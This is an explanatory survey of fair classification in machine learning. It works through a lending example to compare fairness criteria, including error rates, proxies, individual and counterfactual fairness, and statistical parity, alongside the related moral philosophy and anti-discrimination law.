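# Fair Classification in Machine Learning, Moral Philosophy and Anti-Discrimination Law

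## How classifiers decide, and why groups fare differently

A classifier is a rule, learned from past cases, that assigns a person to a category, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants, employers use them to screen job candidates, and in parts of the United States judges see a risk score before they set bail. Fair classification is the study of what people are owed when such a rule sorts them, and of how engineers can correct a rule that treats some social groups worse than others. Most of the literature concerns traits such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected because the law restricts unequal treatment based on them.

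Fairness can be measured in several ways, which give different results in practice. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) applied six definitions of fairness to American home loans and reached markedly different conclusions. Lenders rejected a larger share of Black applicants than of White applicants. Among people who applied to more than one lender and later kept up their payments, Black applicants were also more likely to have been rejected by at least one lender. Yet among borrowers who had only just qualified, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers. This would fit a slightly lower standard for Black applicants, though flawed risk models could produce the same pattern.

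### Features, labels, scores and thresholds

A learning program starts from records of past cases, such as a lender's past loans. Each record holds features, which are facts about the person at the time of the decision (income, debts, years of credit history), and a label, which is the outcome that followed (whether the person repaid). The program searches for a formula that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible. The lender then applies the formula to new applicants, whose labels nobody knows yet.

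The formula normally gives a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the person has the outcome being predicted. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual frequency of the outcome, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 have it.

A threshold turns the score into a decision, and its height depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a lender earns *g* on a repaid loan and loses *l* on a default. Lending to people with a calibrated score of *s* then earns an average of *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l* per loan, which is positive when *s* exceeds *l* / (*g* + *l*). The break-even score is 0.5 if *l* equals *g*. If *l* is three times *g*, the break-even score rises to 0.75, and the lender will refuse many people who are more likely than not to repay.

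### The confusion matrix and a lending example

Some of the applicants a lender approves will repay and some will default, and the same would have been true of those it refuses. If repayment is the "positive" outcome, a true positive is an applicant who gets a loan and repays it, and a false positive is one who gets a loan and defaults. A false negative is an applicant who is refused but would have repaid, and a true negative is one who is refused and would have defaulted. The table of these four counts is called the confusion matrix, and nearly all the rates in the fairness literature are fractions calculated from it.

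Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, A and B. Every applicant has a calibrated score of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.2, and the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5. The groups differ only in how many members have each score.

| Score | Decision | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | approve | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 |
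| 0.6 | approve | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| 0.2 | refuse | 200 | 40 | 500 | 100 |
| All | | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 440 |

In group A, the lender approves 800 people, of whom 580 repay and 220 default. Of the 200 it refuses, 40 would have repaid and 160 would have defaulted. In group B, it approves 500 people, of whom 340 repay and 160 default. Of the 500 it refuses, 100 would have repaid and 400 would have defaulted.

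| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that would repay | 620/1,000 = 62% | 440/1,000 = 44% |
| Selection rate | share of the group that gets a loan | 800/1,000 = 80% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate | of those who would repay, the share approved | 580/620 = 93.5% | 340/440 = 77.3% |
| False positive rate | of those who would default, the share approved | 220/380 = 57.9% | 160/560 = 28.6% |
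| Positive predictive value | of those approved, the share who repay | 580/800 = 72.5% | 340/500 = 68% |
| Accuracy | share of decisions that are correct | 740/1,000 = 74% | 740/1,000 = 74% |

The lender gets 740 of 1,000 decisions right in each group, so a check on accuracy alone would show no difference between the groups. But the 260 mistakes in each group differ in kind: 40 in group A are refusals of people who would have repaid, compared with 100 in group B. A person in group B who would repay has a 22.7% risk of refusal, about three and a half times the risk in group A. A person who would default is twice as likely to get the loan in group A as in group B.

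These differences all arise with a single threshold and with scores that mean the same thing in both groups. Even positive predictive value differs without any fault in the scores, because five in eight approved applicants in group A have the higher passing score of 0.8, compared with two in five in group B.

Published definitions of the false positive rate conflict. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, give the standard one, which divides the number of false positives by the number of people who truly lack the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by the number of people the classifier marks positive, which gives the false discovery rate. In the lending example, the false discovery rate is 27.5% for group A and 32% for group B, so a reader who mistook it for the false positive rate would wrongly conclude that group B has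 the higher false positive rate. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, called the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent". The word "positive" can also mislead, because it refers to the outcome the classifier predicts, whether or not that outcome is good. A false positive in lending receives a loan, while a defendant whom a court's software falsely marks as a future offender may stay in jail.

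### Where the differences come from

The example assumes that the scores are calibrated and that the repayment record is correct. With a real classifier, nobody can assume either, and a gap between groups may have arisen well before anyone set a threshold.

Bias can enter a classifier through its labels. If the labels are past human decisions, a classifier that predicts them well will reproduce whatever prejudice went into them. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a member of staff wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview and adjusted it until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with those of the selection panel. By 1982 the program did all of the initial screening. The application form didn't ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. These were proxies, meaning permitted features that stand in for a protected trait.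 Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. The close match with the panel looked like proof of quality, but it meant that the program had reproduced the panel's bias. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

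St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools: 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. The editorial objected that such percentages mean little without the corresponding share among applicants. What one needs is the selection rate, and nobody could calculate it, because the forms did not record race. (Labels can go wrong without any prejudiced panel, too, as when a hospital's software predicts a patient's bills in place of the patient's illness.)

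Unrepresentative samples can also distort results. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (Baumann and Rumberger, 2018) describes a study by Lum and Isaac of predictive policing in Oakland, California. Police had concentrated their patrols on poor neighborhoods and those with many immigrants, so they recorded more crime there, and a program that learned from their records recommended the same neighborhoods again. Each new round of patrols then added records that seemed to justify the previous round. Drug enforcement targeted Black people about twice as often as White people, although official statistics showed roughly equal rates of drug abuse.

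Lenders have a version of this problem, since they find out whether a person repays only if they lend. In the worked example, the lender never learns whether the 700 people it refuses, a fifth of group A and half of group B, would have repaid. If it retrains the classifier on its own loans, the new sample will contain 800 people from group A and 500 from group B. The sample will leave out the 100 people in group B who would have repaid despite a low score, so the classifier will lack evidence that could have raised the scores of people like them.

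Even with correct labels and a full sample, the features may be less informative about one group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit records of 50 million American consumers and found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default 7–9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. They measured this by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a riskier score than a randomly chosen repayer. Lenders may not normally use protected traits in credit scoring, and a single formula for everyone could fit the majority better. Blattner and Nelson tested whether this explained the gap by training a separate model for each group and by changing the weight of each group in training, but neither step narrowed it much. About half of the gap came from the content of the credit files, many of which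 listed few loans or covered few years. In their economic model of mortgage lending, equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but they tested separate formulas directly, and the result suggests that better statistics alone will not help much.

If the lender in the lending example knew only group B's base rate, it would give all 1,000 members a score of 0.44. That score is perfectly calibrated but below the threshold, so the lender would refuse everyone, including the 440 who would have repaid. If it knew only group A's base rate, it would give everyone in that group a score of 0.62 and a loan. Poor information therefore hurts a group most when its average score is below the threshold. It cannot explain the base rates, because calibrated scores average to the group's base rate however imprecise they are.

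The records may instead be accurate, and the world they describe unjust. Among mortgages that American lenders issued between 2004 and 2021, Elzayn and colleagues found that 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Black borrowers had a median income of $64,000, against $80,000 for White borrowers. Redlining, the past practice of withholding loans from Black neighborhoods, contributed to today's racial gaps in wealth. A lender that predicts default correctly will pass on the effects of such a history. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that automated underwriting systems that do not use race approve minority applicants less often, and that observable risk factors such as credit scores and debt explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals.

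These sources reinforce one another. As Blattner and Nelson point out, people who cannot get credit now will have less in their credit files later, so past injustice makes their future scores noisier. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because their remedies differ. Unbiased labels would have helped a great deal at St George's, but they would not change the difference in wealth between Black and White mortgage applicants.

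### Points of correction and the legal doctrines

Engineers can correct a classifier at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal results to the error it minimizes. Post-processing changes the decisions of a finished classifier, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

United States law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that affects groups unequally and that the decision-maker cannot justify. The nearest European counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. The two American doctrines can conflict when a lender lowers the threshold for group B to reduce an unequal effect, because the lender has to consider who belongs to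 group B.

### Origins

Most of the formal criteria are older than the machine-learning literature on them. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that take federal money, researchers who worked on school and employment tests began to ask how to measure a test's unfairness. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace this history in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018). In the 1960s Anne Cleary called a test biased if a common prediction formula consistently overpredicted or underpredicted one group's later performance. Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness lies in how a test is used, and required the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. (In the lending example that ratio is 1.29 for group A and 1.14 for group B, so the lender fails.) In 1973 Cole proposed equal true positive rates, and Linn described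 equal positive predictive values without endorsing them. By 1976 Petersen and Novick had formulated what is now called equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Then the work all but stopped, in part because nobody could show which criterion to prefer. Computer scientists took up the problem again from about 2008 as "discrimination-aware data mining". Much of that research set out to discover and measure discrimination in databases, and the rest tried to prevent it, according to *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013). One early definition, reprinted in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016), already set the goal of learning from possibly biased records a classifier that predicts accurately and does not discriminate on a given trait. The problem drew wider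 attention in 2016 with the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Two years later Baumann and Rumberger brought moral philosophy, German and European law and the formal criteria together in one survey. They treated equal selection rates as a possible means of affirmative action. They also held that, if no bias has entered the data, equal error rates can satisfy formal equality of opportunity, which requires that people with the same relevant qualifications have the same chance.

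## The view that protected traits should make no difference

Formal equality of opportunity is the view that loans, jobs and university places should go to people according to their relevant qualifications. It usually comes with the anti-classification principle, which forbids decision-makers to judge anyone by race, sex or another protected trait. The American doctrine of disparate treatment and the European ban on direct discrimination both closely follow this principle.

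The case for ignoring protected traits can be made even when they help with prediction. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) point out in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that many laws restrict the use of traits such as genetics, disability and sex even though these may predict what an insurer or employer wants to know. A lender who judged applicants only by their group's base rate of repayment (62% for A, 44% for B) would refuse everyone in group B, and each member who would have repaid could object that other people's defaults are no reason to refuse her. The principle protects members of every group in the same way. It also means the lender does not have to decide how many loans each group ought to get or who should make up for past injustice, questions on which people disagree deeply.

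Defenders of this view can accept unequal results. The lender in the example approves a larger share of group A, but each applicant would have received the same decision with the same score in the other group. Critics reply that discrimination law exists to end the low standing of some groups, and that a rule ignoring group membership can preserve that standing. Legal scholars such as Xiang (2022) call this rival principle anti-subordination.

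### Why deleting the trait fails

Deleting the trait from the data, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, is the obvious way to follow the principle, but it fails because other features can jointly reveal the trait even when no single feature does. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's district and current bank. First Bank serves mostly group A in the east and mostly group B in the west, and Second Bank does the reverse. Within each group, neither district nor bank is related to repayment.

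| District and bank | Group A | Group B | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, First Bank | 450 | 50 | 60.2% |
| West, Second Bank | 450 | 50 | 60.2% |
| East, Second Bank | 50 | 450 | 45.8% |
| West, First Bank | 50 | 450 | 45.8% |

Each district and each bank has 500 applicants from each group, so an auditor who checked the features one at a time would find no link to group membership. Together, the two features predict the group correctly for 90% of applicants. A program that learns from past loans will score the first two rows at 0.602 and the other two at 0.458. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, even though its data don't include group membership.

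Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, use the term "redundant encoding" for a protected trait that can be inferred from other data. They cite a study that used the declared preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own entry would do little to hide the fact. They also show that ignoring a protected trait can cause errors. Suppose the most talented members of one group go into engineering, while those of another go into finance. An employer who looks for talent in finance and ignores group membership will pick the wrong people from the first group.

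### What makes a feature a proxy

A lender might try to delete the proxies as well, but it would first have to know which features are proxies. On one account, a feature is a proxy if it correlates strongly with the trait. This doesn't specify how strong the correlation must be or in which direction it must run. For example, almost all graduates of women's colleges are women, but most women did not attend one. The US Supreme Court faced a similar pattern in a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, in part because the non-veterans included many men as well as women. The court also looked for evidence of an intention to exclude women and found none. This inquiry suggests another account, on which a feature becomes a proxy when someone uses it in order to select by the trait.

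Prince and Schwarcz instead call a feature a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) quotes the example of a Facebook group whose membership predicts insurance claims, but would probably stop doing so in a model that controlled for genetic predisposition to cancer. It also describes a test in which an auditor fits one model without the trait and one with it, then measures how much each relies on the suspect feature. If the second model relies on the feature less, the feature was a proxy for the trait. In the table above, reliance on district and bank would fall to zero.

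Postcodes are a problem for this account because they predict repayment partly through race but also through wealth and income. A strict reading would therefore not count them as a proxy for race, although they are the example most people think of first. On Hellman's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, postcodes are a proxy for race because past housing discrimination and segregation helped to produce the correlation. By the same reasoning, however, a borrower's wealth could also count as a proxy, and a lender can hardly ignore wealth. The choice of account therefore determines how much useful information the lender must discard.

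### Averaging the trait out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep the contested features and remove only their effect as proxies for the protected trait. The modeler first fits the model with the trait included, so that features such as postcode don't pick up the trait's own association with the outcome. She then scores new applicants by averaging the predictions over the possible values of the trait, using the same weights for everyone.

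Let μ(*x*, *d*) be the predicted chance of repayment for someone with permitted features *x* and trait *d*. The two approaches then differ only in their weights:

- Trait deleted: score(*x*) = Σ P(*d* | *x*) × μ(*x*, *d*)
- Trait averaged out: score(*x*) = Σ P(*d*) × μ(*x*, *d*)

Both sums run over the values of the trait. P(*d* | *x*) is the share of people with trait *d* among those with features *x*, so deleting the trait amounts to guessing it from the other features. P(*d*) is the share in the whole population. An applicant from the east who uses First Bank scores 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.602 with the trait deleted. With the trait averaged out, every applicant scores 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.53, because district and bank had no predictive value of their own.

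Pope and Sydnor tested the method on data from an American program that assigns unemployed workers to job-search assistance. They concluded that it removes proxy effects and keeps accuracy that a ban on the contested features would lose. Insurance researchers call the same formula the "discrimination-free price", which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) credits to Lindholm and colleagues.

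To use this method, the modeler needs a record of everyone's trait, which blindness was supposed to make unnecessary. A score of 0.53 also understates how often group A repays and overstates how often group B does. Averaging changes nothing when the trait adds no information. If the lender goes back to its original scores and uses the score as its only feature, the selection rates stay at 80% and 50%. Someone who thinks that gap is unfair must object to more than the use of proxies.

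### Similar people, similar decisions

Dwork and colleagues drop blindness altogether and start from the maxim that similar people should receive similar decisions. Carey and Wu trace this idea, now known as individual fairness, to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency. It needs a metric, a function *d*(*x*, *y*) that gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are entirely different. The classifier may use chance, so that it gives each person a probability of each outcome. For a decision with two outcomes, where *p*(*x*) is person *x*'s probability of getting a loan, the condition for every pair of people is

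|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

With more than two outcomes, the statistical distance between the two people's probability distributions replaces the difference on the left. Many rules satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues pick the one that minimizes the decision-maker's expected loss. Both the loss and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so a computer can find the best rule efficiently by linear programming, a standard method.

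Suppose a regulator defines the distance between two loan applicants as the difference in their scores. The lender's threshold then breaks the rule, because applicants with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 are 0.4 apart but their chances of a loan differ by 1. If the lender earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses one on a default, the solution to the linear program is to approve everyone at 0.8, 80% of those at 0.6 and 40% of those at 0.2. The lender's profit falls from 540 units to 348, and the selection rates become 82% for group A and 64% for group B.

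The remaining gap of 18 points is the largest that this metric permits. Dwork and colleagues proved that the gap between two groups cannot exceed their "Earthmover distance", the smallest average distance that members of one group must move for its distribution to match the other's. Here, 300 of group B's 1,000 members must move from 0.2 to 0.8, a distance of 0.6, so the average distance is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Individual fairness thus leads to nearly equal selection rates if the groups are close on the metric, but permits a wide gap if they are far apart.

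The condition's value therefore depends on who supplies the metric. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also admitted that one of the hardest parts of their proposal is justifying the assumption that a metric is available. Credit scores already serve as a rough metric, but critics dispute the scores themselves. If a reliable borrower gets a low score because she has little credit history, the metric will place her far from equally reliable borrowers, and the condition will do little for her. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) adds that if similarity depends on a sensitive feature missing from the data, the metric may be arbitrarily complex for a learning program, and people may have to supply judgments of similarity themselves.

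The mathematics works with any metric. Dwork and colleagues compare an adjusted metric with the practice in some American admissions offices of adding points to disadvantaged students' test scores. Such a metric could treat the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of other groups, on the ground that unequal schooling has hidden their potential. A strict defender of formal equality would reject this. Dwork and colleagues quote the economist Calsamiglia, who observed that philosophers who favor equality of opportunity differ mainly over which characteristics are irrelevant. Choosing a metric raises the same disagreement.

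### Counterfactual fairness

One could instead ask whether this applicant would have received the same decision with a different race or sex. American courts use a similar "but-for" test, in which they change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the idea into a criterion for classifiers. It requires a causal model, which consists of observed variables, unobserved background factors *U*, and equations that state how each variable depends on its causes. With *A* for the protected trait, *X* for the person's other features and Ŷ for the prediction, the classifier is counterfactually fair if

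P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every prediction *y* and every value *a′* that the trait could take. The subscript A←a′ means that one sets the trait to *a′* in the model and lets everything downstream of it change accordingly. Both sides describe the same person, with the features and trait she actually has.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers (*U*) have more accidents (*Y*) and like red cars (*X*). Members of one racial group (*A*) also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The causal graph is *A* → *X* ← *U* → *Y*. In a numerical version, *A* is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, *X* = *A* + *U*, and *Y* = *U*. A member of the group with *X* = 3 therefore has *U* = 2 and *Y* = 2.

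1. Abduction: infer the background factor from the facts. Since 3 = 1 + *U*, her *U* is 2.
2. Action: change the trait, so that *A* = 0.
3. Prediction: work out the rest again. *X* is now 0 + 2 = 2, and the classifier makes a new prediction from the new values.

An insurer who deletes race must predict accidents from red cars alone. If the groups are of equal size and *U* has a variance of 0.75, the best linear predictor is 0.75 × *X*, apart from a constant. It gives 2.25 for her as she is and 1.5 if she were of the other race, so she pays more because of her race. If the insurer includes race, the best predictor is *X* − *A*, which gives 2 in both cases. Here the insurer must use race to cancel its effect on the choice of car.

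Including the trait does not work if the trait affects the outcome itself, as when discrimination harms women's careers and a university wants to predict career success. Kusner and colleagues' general method is to predict only from things that the trait does not cause, including inferred background factors. They tested it on survey data about 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. The typical error was 0.873 with all the features and 0.894 without race and sex. It was 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair predictors, one of which used an inferred factor they called "knowledge". When they changed students' race in a simulation, the predictions of the first two models shifted. However, they generated the simulated students from their own causal model, so the simulation could not show that that causal model was right.

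No data could fully settle which causal model is correct. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even if researchers could run experiments on every variable. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) likewise notes that a different graph or different equations would change the counterfactual answer.

The criterion also demands much more than anti-classification does. Suppose prejudiced employers make it harder for members of group B to find steady work, and some of them default as a result. A lender that predicts those defaults perfectly is still unfair by this standard, because the same people would not have defaulted had they been in group A. The lender must lend as if the prejudice had never affected them. Kusner and colleagues show that, when the background factors can be determined exactly from the observed features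 and the trait, a classifier based on those factors alone gives both groups equal selection rates.

### Allowing some causal routes

Path-specific versions avoid this conclusion by letting the trait influence the decision through some routes and not others. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses the standard example, graduate admission at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people.

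In a causal graph, sex affects admission through the choice of department and perhaps also directly. Someone who regards the choice as the applicant's own can permit that route. If one then changes the applicant's sex but keeps her department the same, the classifier's decision should not change. Kilbertus, Rojas Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, find it tedious to evaluate every path and prefer to label certain variables as proxies, whose influence the modeler must remove, or as "resolving" variables, through which the trait may legitimately act.

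Neither version specifies which routes to permit. Kusner and colleagues call the Berkeley gap acceptable if free choice overrides whatever cultural background led women to those departments. A critic who thinks schools steer girls away from some subjects would draw the same graph but forbid the route. Income raises the same problem in the lending example, since a regulator could treat it as a legitimate qualification or as the result of discrimination at work.

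### Whether race and sex can be causes

All of these tests depend on being able to change a person's race or sex while holding something else fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this makes sense. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, which one could alter without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of it. If every Catholic went to temple on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now.

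They hold that sex works similarly. The social meaning of sex includes the facts that more men than women study mathematics and that people associate the subject with men. An analyst who asks how a department would treat women in a world without that pattern is asking about a different category. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer may be irrational or unkind, but the decision lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Trying to isolate the "direct effect" of sex from all its social consequences therefore removes what made the discrimination wrong. They do not conclude that every practice that acts on sex is wrongful. They want first an account of what makes up the category, and then a moral argument.

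Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. In their view, changing someone's race in a model is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make all of them together. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) gives a more developed reply. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés with stereotypically Black or White names, and the names affected how often employers called back. The experiment changed a signal of race, not anyone's race, and Weinberger argues that people who accept that race is a social construct can still regard it as a sound causal test for discrimination.

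The reply works well for an employer who reads names. But Weinberger sets aside redlining and other practices that rely on indirect proxies, which he considers more complicated. A credit classifier that never receives a name is closer to those cases. He also says that someone who suspects discrimination in hiring is presumably not asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a member of another race. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, requires answering a very similar question, since every feature downstream of race has to change too. His defense of experiments with signals therefore gives their criterion little support.

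The two sides partly agree about the experiments. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, but argues that any such test depends on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires. Weinberger agrees that whether a name counts as a signal for race depends partly on sociological and moral questions.

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) compares real people instead of imagining a change of race. He proposes matching members of two groups who are alike in every respect except the trait, and measuring fairness on the matched pairs. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues report in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* that he argues matching will reduce the conflict between equal error rates and equal positive predictive values. Matching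 the loan applicants by score gives 200 pairs at 0.8, 300 at 0.6 and 200 at 0.2. Among these 700 pairs, the lender approves 71% of each group, 68% of the approved applicants in each group repay, and every other difference between the groups also disappears.

The matching leaves out 300 people from group A with scores of 0.8 and 300 from group B with scores of 0.2. If A and B were racial groups and the low scores reflected low incomes, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could object that low income is part of what it means socially to belong to group B. On that view, matching would have removed the disadvantage that the comparison was supposed to measure.

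## The views that judge a classifier by how groups fare

Instead of matching people by score, one can compare whole groups as they are. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, does this by requiring equal selection rates. With Ŷ = 1 for the favorable decision and *A* for the protected trait, the condition for any two groups *a* and *b* is

P(Ŷ = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *A* = *b*).

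The lender in the example approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, so it fails parity. It would also fail the American "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb for hiring that says the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher. An auditor can check parity without knowing who would have repaid, which helps if nobody trusts the repayment record.

Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates only among people who share some characteristic *L* that the decision-maker may legitimately consider:

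P(Ŷ = 1 | *L* = *l*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | *L* = *l*, *A* = *b*).

Berkeley's graduate admissions came close to meeting this condition if *L* is the applicant's choice of department. The lender meets it exactly if *L* is the credit score, since it treats everyone with the same score alike. The conditional version can therefore require almost nothing or almost as much as full parity, depending on what counts as legitimate.

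The usual moral justification for parity is substantive equality of opportunity, which Baumann and Rumberger define as the view that people with the same talents and ambition should be able to achieve the same outcomes in life. Unlike formal equality, this view also considers the chances people had to acquire their qualifications. Its supporters want the state to provide health care and education to children from disadvantaged families, and some also favor quotas, such as the German rule that women must hold 30% of the seats on large companies' supervisory boards. In *Impossibility of What?*, Green (2021) argues that most work on algorithmic fairness is too formal and too narrow to help much in pursuing equality.

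If talent and ambition are equally common in both groups, the groups would do equally well under substantive equality of opportunity, so a gap in selection rates is evidence that something has gone wrong. The cause may lie in the lender's data or in the applicants' earlier lives, so the gap alone doesn't show that the lender should close it.

### Trusting the data or assuming that groups are equal

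Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct space, the qualities a decision-maker wants to judge, from the observed space, the measurements it has. A college may want to admit students with grit, for example, but have only applicants' answers to a survey about it. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so anyone who calls a classifier fair has to assume something about it.

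One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially accurate. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially alike in the qualities being measured, so a gap in the measurements comes from how they were made. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose recorded reoffending rate is higher only because police are more likely to arrest its members for the same crime. Friedler and colleagues showed that a classifier can guarantee similar treatment for truly similar people only under the first assumption, while methods that equalize results across groups rely on the second.

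The lending example rests on the first assumption. If the groups were really alike, 800 people in group B would deserve a passing score, and the lender would be wrongly refusing 300 of them. Selecting 80% of each group would then correct a measurement error, but the lender would still have to work out which 300 people it had misjudged.

"We're all equal" could mean that the groups have equal abilities now or that they had equal potential at birth. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) distinguish the two and use "life's bias" to mean whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability. They take an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. If lenders let men pay late without recording it, the record is biased. If women find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents,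 the record is correct and the gap comes from life's bias.

Hertweck and colleagues argue that the two cases are morally alike in that the women are not responsible for either bias, and it seems unfair for them to be disadvantaged by it. This suggests that one should enforce parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust. Moral theories disagree about which influences are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people are not responsible. Others see nothing unjust in parents reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and gives those children an advantage. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a group's history and still disagree about whether to enforce parity.

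### Compounding injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, points out that better data collection will remove errors caused by injustice, but accurate data will still record injustice. She argues that people have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice, which can be a reason not to act on accurate data. Someone compounds an injustice if she takes it, or its immediate effects, as her reason for acting and thereby makes the harm worse. A life insurer does this if it charges a woman more because her partner has abused her, even if abuse does predict an earlier death.

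In Hellman's lending case, Darnell earns less than he would have if employers had not discriminated against him because he is Black. A lender that refuses him a loan because of his income adds to the harm. The lender might try to avoid this by having a learning program find other predictors, such as credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged his credit, discrimination may have harmed his health, and men with low incomes are less likely to marry. Using these predictors may therefore compound the same injustice.

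Hellman does not claim that the lender must approve Darnell. Her reason must be weighed against others, including the lender's interest in being repaid, and she accepts that it may make a difference only for applicants who fall just short of the usual standard. Her principle thus supports some leniency toward people near the threshold but gives no particular reason to equalize selection rates. In the example, nobody in group B is near the threshold, since everyone the lender refuses has a score of 0.2.

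### Patterned inequality

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, focuses instead on the future effects of inequality. He argues that inequality is especially harmful when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers who learn that the trait predicts skill will use it as a proxy for skill, and people who expect to be turned away have less reason to acquire the skill, so the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Where neighborhoods and friendships also divide along racial lines, one person's bad luck reduces the opportunities of others in the group. Stigma then leads outsiders to accept the group's troubles as normal.

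This is a version of the anti-subordination principle, but Eidelson holds that the case for breaking up a harmful pattern would be just as strong if the pattern had come about innocently. The case also doesn't depend on classifiers making mistakes, since even a perfectly accurate one would reproduce the pattern. Real classifiers make the pattern worse, because the members of a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to look less promising in advance than other people who would succeed. In the lending example, group B makes up 41.5% of the people who would repay but gets only 38.5% of the loans. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.7, group B's share of the loans would fall to 28.6%.

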